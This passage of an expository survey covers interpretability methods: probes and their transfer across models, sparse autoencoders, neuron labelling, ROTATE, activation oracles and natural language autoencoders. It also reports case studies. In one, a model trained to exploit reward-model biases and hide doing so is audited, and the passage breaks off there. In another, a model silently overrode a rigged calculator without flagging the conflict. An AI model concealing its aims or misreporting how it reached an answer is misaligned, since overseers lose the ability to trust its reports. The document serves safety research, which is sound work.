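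Both objections are somewhat reasonable for parts of speech, but weaker for the analogies. The worry about "peso" is that the probe memorizes word pairs, helped by activations that make "Mexico" easy to recognize. A control task that measures how well the probe can do this is the right one, even if the task doesn't resemble language.

The method is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, presents it as a check on high probe accuracy. Researchers now also adapt the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning.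 One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments beat this control, so they detect more than position.

### Reusing a probe on the next version of a model

A probe takes work to build, and developers replace their models often. Whether an old probe works on a new model depends mostly on how developers made the new one. If they trained the old model further, the code tends to survive. Belrose and colleagues fitted a tuned lens to LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. The lens did about as well on conversations as one fitted to Vicuna itself, and was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse on general text.

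Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested this with probes for harmful requests. He trained the probes on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek-R1. He measured the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random unsafe request higher than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.88 and 0.93 on the base models and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the successors.

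This happened even though the code had changed, with the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one turning by 17 to 35 degrees. In the reasoning models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a request begins with "How", turned by similar amounts, so the change was not specific to safety.

Geometry explains why the probes still worked. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a fixed weight vector, so it detects only movement along that vector. If the direction between safe and unsafe requests turns by an angle θ, the separation along the old direction shrinks to cos θ of its original size, or 87% for a turn of 30 degrees. Under simple assumptions, the probes should have kept 82 to 86% of the separation in the reasoning models. They kept 88 to 98%, perhaps because part of the turn was perpendicular to their weight vectors.

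A probe can still work on a different model and have the wrong label. Tsatsos trained the probes on harmful and harmless requests that share the same alarming words, as in killing a person and killing a computer process. A classifier given only the text scored 0.73 on these requests, far below the probes. On requests from another source, the text classifier scored 0.64 and the probes scored between 0.67 and 0.84. The probes also flagged 29 to 42% of the requests from that source that sounded harmful but weren't, so "sounds harmful" would be a more accurate label than "harmful" for much of what they detect. Tsatsos ran no interventions, so we also don't know whether the models use these directions.

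If the new model was trained from a different random initialization, the old probe won't work unchanged, because the axes are different and often the number of dimensions is too. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, address this with the anchor method of Moschella and colleagues. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector and replace it with its angles to the vectors for 300 or 600 anchor texts. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then be used on the angles in another, without any labels from the new model.

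On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their advantage over guessing, but the results varied a lot. For predicting the right answer to a multiple-choice question, the AUC barely fell on the science questions of SciQ (from 0.994 to 0.992). On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it fell from 0.89 to 0.73, a loss of about two fifths of the advantage over guessing. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained directly on the new model could read the property well, so two models can contain the same information but arrange it differently.

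Alpman (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, also moved probes between models using unlabelled text. The probes that transferred best were very simple ones with no settings to tune. Alpman found that aligning two models' activations more closely does not necessarily make a probe transfer better. Similarly, the angle of rotation was a poor predictor of accuracy in Tsatsos's tests. In practice, the only way to know whether an old probe still works is to test it on the new model with some labelled examples.

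The Hyperdimensional Probe has the advantage that its codebook doesn't depend on any language model, so "peso" can keep the same 4,096 numbers from one model to the next. Only the network that maps states to the codebook has to change, and Bronzini and colleagues trained a separate one for each of their six models. It is hard to predict from these studies whether such a network would keep working after the language model is trained further. The geometry that helps a linear probe keep working doesn't carry over to a network with several nonlinear layers, which may respond to a 30-degree rotation in ways that a single angle can't describe.

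## Features named from the examples that activate them

The Hyperdimensional Probe can identify only the concepts that somebody put in its codebook. Researchers can also start by looking for directions that divide the code into natural units, then collect the inputs that activate each unit, and finally choose a name that fits those inputs.

The obvious units are neurons, the single entries of the list inside a layer. They are not arbitrary in the way that the entries of the residual stream are. But many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They suspected superposition, so they looked for units that each combine several neurons.

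### The sparse autoencoder

Their tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and has length 1, fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in x, and b is a constant. A single layer ending in a ReLU computes the strengths, so none of them is negative. Training adjusts this layer and the directions to make

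‖x − b − Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

as small as possible, on average, over a great many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features, and the number λ sets how much it counts.

The codes for cat (1, 0), dog (0.8, 0.6) and car (0, 1) illustrate the effect of the penalty. If the dictionary contains all three directions, the autoencoder can rebuild the code for dog exactly as either 1 × dog or 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car. The penalty is λ for the first and 1.4λ for the second, so training favors the first. The ReLU lets the autoencoder use dog alone. For example, it can compute the strength of dog as ReLU(2.5 × first number + 2.5 × second number − 2.5), which is 1 for dog and 0 for both cat and car. This separates three concepts in two dimensions, which no rotation can do. However, the autoencoder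 would also represent an input that really contained 0.8 × cat + 0.6 × car as dog, because the code would be the same.

The penalty also makes the reconstruction slightly inaccurate. With λ = 0.2, the best strength for dog is 0.9 rather than 1, because raising it from 0.9 to 1 would add more to the penalty than it would take off the error. In real models, the loss in performance was large, at least in the early years. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one point in a language model with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The dictionary's labels don't describe what the network was doing with the part of the activations missing from the reconstruction.

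Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They produced dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 most closely. During training, they reset features that had stopped responding to anything so that these matched activations the dictionary was representing badly.

### Nothing in the objective rewards readability

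Both terms of the objective are numerical sums that don't use words or human judgment. A direction that responds to an odd assortment of texts is as good under this objective as one that responds to dogs, as long as it is rarely active and helps with the reconstruction. Researchers hope that the network's own concepts are sparse and that people share them, in which case a sparse code will also be readable.

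Sparsity alone doesn't guarantee this. Bricken and colleagues first tried training language models whose neurons were rarely active, even to the point of allowing only one active neuron at a time, and the neurons were still hard to interpret. They explain why with a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network knows the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three, which gives an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to both A and B, the network always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favors the neuron that is harder to name, although there is no superposition here at all. (An autoencoder minimizes squared error instead, which need not have this effect.)

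The objective also does not depend on what later layers do with a feature. Bricken and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a feature's effect on the output can then serve as an independent check on its label. They also chose a simple autoencoder because stronger search methods might recover features from the activations that the network itself cannot use. An autoencoder is about as powerful as one layer of the network, so the network can plausibly use the features it recovers.

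Researchers looked for a single number to measure whether an autoencoder was working and found nothing satisfactory, so somebody has to look at the features and see whether they make sense.

### From activations to a label

A person can label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly and writing down what they have in common, but doing this for 131,072 features would take too long. In 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used language models to label neurons in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*. One model reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, along with the activation at each word, and proposes a short label. Another model reads the label and some text, without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1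 if the label predicts them perfectly and about 0 if it is useless.

Neurons did badly in both kinds of test. According to Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), the OpenAI project found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got a 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. Results like these helped persuade researchers to study learned features instead.

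A low score may also mean that the labelling went wrong. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that responds most strongly to text about the Titanic. Its top examples clearly point to the label "Titanic", but its weaker activations include other sea voyages, steam engines and other technology of the time, which suggests something broader. An automatic tool also listed several functions for the neuron that seemed unrelated to ships. Closer inspection showed that the neuron often responded just before the word "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the words before each activation, while a language model's neurons help predict the word after.

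### High scores for the wrong label

Labels can also fail in the other direction and predict activations well while naming only something that goes along with the real cause. Suppose a neuron responds whenever a text states a distance (an invented example). Its top examples happen to be reports of marathons, so the labelling model proposes "running". Here are the neuron's activations in eight passages, with the predictions from that label:

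| Passages | Real activation | Predicted from "running" |
|---|---|---|
| Two marathon reports | 10 | 10 |
| Four passages about other things | 0 | 0 |
| Directions to a farm, with distances | 10 | 0 |
| An essay on running shoes | 0 | 10 |

The correlation is 1 on the first six passages but falls to 0.47 on all eight. The formula is correct, but a random sample of text will contain plenty of passages about other things and very few that separate running from distances. The choice of text therefore has a lot of influence on the score. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists earlier evidence that explanations of neurons change with the dataset among the reasons researchers gave up on neurons.

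Top examples make the problem worse, because the inputs that activate a neuron most usually have several distinctive properties. A marathon report, for example, is about running, contains numbers, names a city and appears in the sports pages. Any of these could become the label, and only inputs that activate the neuron more weakly would show which one is right.

Even the label "distances", which would get a perfect score here, describes only what activates the neuron, not what later layers do with its output. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, give a real case in which a neuron's inputs give a misleading picture of its output. A neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a prompt about a password-cracking program and in another about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two prompts seem unrelated, but the program is John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John, and in both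 cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. The automatic description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention the name.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic worry. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found voxels that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of voxels it tested. The paper reports that sparse autoencoders, probes and even causal analyses can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A random network still turns different texts into different numbers, so some directions in it will respond mainly to Korean, and "Korean" will accurately describe what activates them. Running the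 same labelling on an untrained copy of a network would show how much of the score comes from the text alone.

### ROTATE and a neuron's weights

Some recent methods, including *Circuit Insights* (2025), use a unit's weights rather than only the examples that activate it. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) describe one such method, ROTATE, in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. In the models they studied, each neuron has two weight vectors that determine when it is active and a third that it multiplies by its activation and adds to the residual stream. All three are in the same space as the stream, so multiplying any of them by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, as in the logit lens.

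These scores look like noise for most neurons, but when a neuron has a clear theme, a few related tokens stand out and the rest have scores near the average. Kurtosis, which Elhage and colleagues used to detect special axes in the residual stream, measures how strongly those few scores stand out. Avrahamy and colleagues tested it on neurons in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B that earlier researchers had found to represent single concepts. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

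ROTATE therefore turns a neuron's weight vector w into a nearby vector v whose token scores have high kurtosis. It does so by minimizing

1 − cos(w, v) − λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores).

The cosine keeps v close to the original neuron. Without it, the search could end at any direction with a striking list of tokens. After finding a vector, ROTATE hides the tokens that stand out and searches again, 50 times per weight vector. Each result is a "vocabulary channel", a part of the neuron associated with one group of words.

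This search needs no text, but labelling the channels does. A language model names each channel from its 50 highest-scoring tokens and the passages that activate it most, so the second half of the method still relies on examples.

Avrahamy and colleagues tested the labels in two ways on 100 random neurons in each of four layers. In the first test, a language model wrote 40 examples that fitted a label and 40 that didn't, and the label passed if the neuron was significantly more active on the first set. In the second, a language model saw a passage that strongly activates the neuron and had to choose the label of the right channel from five, where four belonged to other neurons. The comparison columns give the better of two versions of the same procedure with features from sparse autoencoders:

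| Model and layer | Labels that pass: ROTATE | Autoencoder | Random | Right label of five: ROTATE | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, layer 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1, layer 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2, layer 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2, layer 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

ROTATE did better everywhere, but more than half its labels in Gemma failed a fairly lenient test. The comparison is also a little unfair to the autoencoders. These autoencoders had been trained to decompose residual stream activations, and Avrahamy and colleagues adapted them to decompose neuron weights instead.

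The first test, which they call a measure of faithfulness, checks only whether a concept activates the neuron. Their interventions are a stronger test. When they removed a channel from a neuron's input weights, the neuron nearly stopped responding to the passages they had assigned to that channel, and responded almost as before to the others. Part of the drop follows from the geometry, because they had assigned each passage to the channel that best matched its activation. The small effect on the other passages is more informative, because it suggests that the channels are separate.

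On the output side, they fed a neuron's output vector to the model after a prompt that got it to repeat words, and collected the words it produced. Removing a channel made that channel's words 87 to 90% less frequent. Removing a different channel made those words 14 to 24% more frequent on average, though with a very wide spread. So the output vector contains the words that the labels describe. In this test, however, the model received the vector by itself. In ordinary text, the neuron's output is one of thousands of additions to the stream, so the words might matter much less.

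ROTATE's clearest advantage is on examples that other methods don't use. Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel labels into full descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1 and had a language model choose between these and descriptions from other methods. On passages ranked 100th to 500th by how strongly they activate the neuron, ROTATE won 63 to 69% of comparisons against the best method that uses only activating examples. On the highest-ranked passages, it was nearly tied with a simpler method that combines top examples with the neuron's token scores. A description written from the top 20 examples explains the top 100 quite well, but evidently leaves out much of what the neuron does when it is moderately active.

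### Cammarata's case for neurons

Sparse autoencoders and ROTATE both start from the assumption that a typical neuron is a tangle of unrelated concepts. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that this was mostly a mistake. (His claim concerns neurons, not the entries of the residual stream.)

Much of the original evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car neuron in it whose output seemed to spread into several dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons, from which later layers would retrieve it, and the case became the standard example of superposition. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second example of the right kind.

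Another neuron in the same network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. People labeled it "cats and cars" after looking at its top examples and naming the objects in them. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. If he is right, a plain V should activate it, and a cat photographed from an angle that hides the V should not. "V shape" would then be a better label, and the neuron would detect only one feature.

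Cammarata also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training images. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99 to 100%. He trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader concepts, with one neuron covering many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each, but they didn't combine unrelated concepts in one neuron. This is the strongest part of the argument, because if a lack of room caused neurons to combine unrelated concepts, the small networks should have done it the most.

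For language models, the evidence is more tentative. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He warns that these numbers are only a rough guide and depend on how far one looks into the weak activations and on what counts as one job.

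Whether a neuron's examples look like a mixture depends on what counts as one thing. Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures grew step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, but someone looking for such a chain could probably connect many pairs of unrelated things. Watching the neuron during training helps rule out an invented chain, because it shows whether the steps happened in that order. But for most neurons in a large model, people have only the finished list of examples and an opinion about whether the items are related.

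### Tests of neuron labels

In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders. This removes one of the main reasons to prefer autoencoders, since they are trained for sparsity.

In Goodfire's technical follow-up to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks (the experts). When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to 0, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. A neuron's influence comes mainly from its strongest 3% of activations in either direction. This partly answers the complaint about top examples, because the weaker activations that a label leaves out may have little effect on the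 network's output.

They then had AI agents experiment on each neuron and write a description of it. Given the description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, and the label "running" in the invented example above would pass it too, because random text is rarely about running or distances. A model also used the descriptions to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is harder to do with a wrong label.

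In the most interesting test, Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and then substituted activations that another model had predicted from the neuron's description alone. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could at best repair. Like McCoy and colleagues' test of rebuilt codes, this is an intervention, and it shows that the descriptions capture when the neuron matters. It can't show that a description is right about why the neuron matters, because the description "running" would repair the damage in every marathon report. Tigges and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

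Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so its output can have a stable meaning even if its inputs are very mixed, as with the neuron for "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

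*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tests the labels in use. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the stream changed the models' behavior about as well as trained methods did. This is evidence at the fifth level on Shi and colleagues' scale, a level that labels from top examples alone seldom reach.

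Older networks may be different. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, gave less complete and less interpretable explanations than the directions of greatest variation in its activations. AlexNet is even older than InceptionV1, so this fits Cammarata's view that the early architectures were messy. It also means his conclusion has to be checked for each architecture.

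### Objections and the number of neurons

Cammarata's essay drew enthusiastic reactions, but several researchers objected. *Media Monitor* reports their views from the MIT Technology Review article. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly. Cammarata replied that some people had taken his claims too far, that the good news has limits and isn't a full solution, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

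In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defends the search for deep causal theories of how models work. His remark about a hunch was fair in October, but the measurements that Tigges and colleagues published in November weaken it. Hilton raises a different objection, that even if 90% of neurons have a clear job, a list of those jobs doesn't explain how a model writes a proof or refuses a request.

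The size of that gap depends on how many neurons take part at once. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token if their loss may rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models need more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is too many labels for anyone to read for every token, however good each label is. In the other three families of ordinary models, the number grows by a factor of between 1.4 and 6.1.

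The Goodfire figure also looks less impressive in this study. Tigges and colleagues did not cut neurons from one expert, which processes every token. When that expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%, though a better way of ranking the neurons lowers the share to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model sorts tokens among its experts. A neuron that receives only a certain kind of token will look specialized even if it responds to most of the tokens it gets. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested this on Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends much less on which token it is, and hasn't yet tested the 90% estimate itself.

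Another objection is to testing the labels on ordinary text. This research is meant partly to explain harmful behavior that nobody expected and to anticipate it in new situations, as the LessWrong author testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. Labels from ordinary text are least reliable in those cases. If running and distances have appeared together in every passage that activated a neuron so far, the first text to separate them may be the one in which the model does something strange.

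Much of the work on sparse autoencoders began on Anthropic's interpretability team, whose priorities have since changed. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main aim used to be to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out what was happening inside a model when it did something it shouldn't have. To do that, an investigator needs to explain one particular state of the model, which may involve thousands of labelled neurons or features at once.

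## Language models trained to describe activations

Researchers can have a language model, called a verbalizer, describe a whole state in a few sentences so that they don't have to read thousands of labels for it. Language models begin by looking up a vector for each token of the prompt, so researchers can put a placeholder in the prompt, replace its vector with the activation, and ask the model what the placeholder means. Models can do this without being trained for it, but not well. Training them is difficult because nobody has a list of activations with correct descriptions.

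### Activation oracles

One solution is to train the verbalizer on activations from texts whose content the researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example in which a user tells a chat model to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The training example consists of an activation from that conversation, a question about how the assistant engages the user, and an answer that mentions the paradox. After training on many such examples, the verbalizer can answer new questions about new activations. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles, and found that they do better if they first learn to reproduce the text an activation came from.

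Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles of their own, which had two weaknesses. Their scores moved by about 10% in either direction when the questions were worded differently. They also made things up confidently. In a test about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle explained the assistant's answer with an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. (The training was simple and used only one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.)

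An oracle may also base its answer on the question instead of the activation. If an investigator asks whether the model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer yes just because that sounds plausible. The training examples are also limited to properties for which researchers can determine the right answer.

### Models that explain their own features

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, work first released in November 2025, get the right answers from interpretability tools. They trained several language models to take a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in Llama-3.1-8B and write the feature's existing label. They then tested these explainers on new features, with another language model judging how well the new labels matched the existing ones. For whole activations, which have no existing labels, they used the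 correlation between real activations and those predicted from the description. Both scores have a maximum of 1:

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Match with existing labels | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B, its predecessor | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting map | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, fitted starting map | 0.74 | 0.34 |
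| Label of the most similar training feature | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B, best of five attempts | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, since Llama-3.1-8B explains itself better than a 70-billion-parameter model does. Much of this advantage seems to come from sharing the same axes. Llama-3-8B, a different model, explains Llama-3.1-8B just as well, evidently because its activations are similar. The larger model needs a linear map to bring Llama-3.1-8B's activations into its own space. Fitting this map in advance to align the two codes raised the larger model's score on whole activations from 0.13 to 0.34. Li and colleagues also think that similar activations make a model a good explainer. Sharing a code reduces the training data needed, too. With 0.8% of the features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71 to 89% of its final scores,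 depending on the test.

The existing labels describe what activates a feature, not what the feature does, so an explainer trained on them has the same limitation. Another of Li and colleagues' experiments avoids it by training on the results of interventions, which show what a state does in the network. They gave a model the words "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed and to what. Qwen3-8B learned to predict the result of such changes to itself exactly in 64% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same results, was exactly right in 54%, and Qwen3-8B without this training in 5%. But every training example requires an intervention, and the predictions cover only the kinds of intervention carried out.

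### The natural language autoencoder

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, published a method in May 2026 that needs no right answers. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a text z. The reconstructor reads only the text and turns it back into a vector R(z). Training makes the average squared error

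L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

as small as possible, over a large number of activations, all scaled to length 1.

The reconstructor contains the model's layers up to the one h came from, followed by a learned linear map and a constant. It learns by ordinary regression, with the text as input and h as the target. The verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the versions for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

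To measure success, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average and 1 if it is always exactly right.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when an activation takes the place of a word in its input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on summaries. They cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 for the four or five features of each text that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write these summaries from the activations at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Training on the reconstruction error then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8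 for the study's NLAs, which cover Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The error L does not require the text to be readable. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Training therefore also includes a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to the style of the summaries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes this penalty as the distance between the verbalizer's current next-token probabilities and those it had after the warm start.

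### What a good reconstruction requires

The text can leave out a lot and still allow a good reconstruction. Suppose the verbalizer writes "animal" for the codes of cat (1, 0) and dog (0.8, 0.6), and "vehicle" for the code of car (0, 1). The best reconstructor then returns (0.9, 0.3), the point halfway between cat and dog, for "animal" and (0, 1) for "vehicle". The average squared error is 0.067 and the average squared distance from the mean is 0.356, so the FVE is 1 − 0.067/0.356, or 0.81. This is about as good as the best real NLAs, although the text is the same for cat and dog.

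The text doesn't have to be true either. If the verbalizer always wrote "furniture" instead of "animal", the reconstructor could learn to return (0.9, 0.3) for "furniture", and the FVE would still be 0.81. The warm start makes this unlikely, because both models begin by using words in their normal senses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes by altering the descriptions. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their bullet points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect did not grow during training, so the reconstructor does not rely much on the exact choice or order of words. Removing contradictions or condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE a lot, but these changes also remove content. The tests can't rule out that the verbalizer consistently uses some words in the wrong sense, because such a word could survive a paraphrase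 or a translation.

The verbalizer could also get a good reconstruction by copying the original text, because the reconstructor could then recompute the activation from it. Some descriptions do quote the text, but descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, and some activations come from texts too long to copy in full.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as facts about the user that follow from the conversation. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These tests show that NLAs improve with training, but not that an NLA is the best way to get the information, since a language model that just read the original text would do well on all of them.

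### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

Interventions provide better evidence. Earlier research at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 chooses a rhyming word before it begins the line that ends with that word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the analysis on Opus 4.6 with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

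They edited this description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into vectors, and they added a multiple of the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. With a large enough multiple, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit" and switched to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, though some of the lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

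However, a vector made from the word "mouse" might make a model write "mouse" even if the model had no plan for the rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried an edit that didn't contain the new answer. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but put a formula in the system prompt that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The NLA's description of the activation at the end of the formula included the reward for even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the activation. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did.

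This is a better test, since the edit only reverses the value of even numbers and the model has to work out the consequence. But the behavior is sensitive to small changes in the prompt and does not seem to occur in the public version of the model. Replacing an activation also worked less well than adding a difference. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the activation at the line break with the reconstruction of the "mouse" text, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. Haiku 3.5 did when they used an NLA from the layer where the earlier research had located the plan.

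### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka". When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In four other conversations, where the model replied in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, the descriptions also kept mentioning the language of the coming reply, and hardly ever any other foreign language.

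The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's real first language as something other than English. The researchers therefore suspected that some training data had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they searched for such data and found it. This is impressive evidence because the descriptions pointed to something nobody had known, and the researchers could check it without the NLA. It also shows the NLA's advantage over an oracle, since nobody would have thought to ask an oracle whether the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker.

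In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had relied on an answer it had worked out in advance. A separate method, which traces how features influence one another, confirmed this. Features for "ends with 91" were active before the tool had returned anything, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

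### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

Anthropic also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to misbehave. They first trained it on invented documents about a supposed Oxford University study of reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

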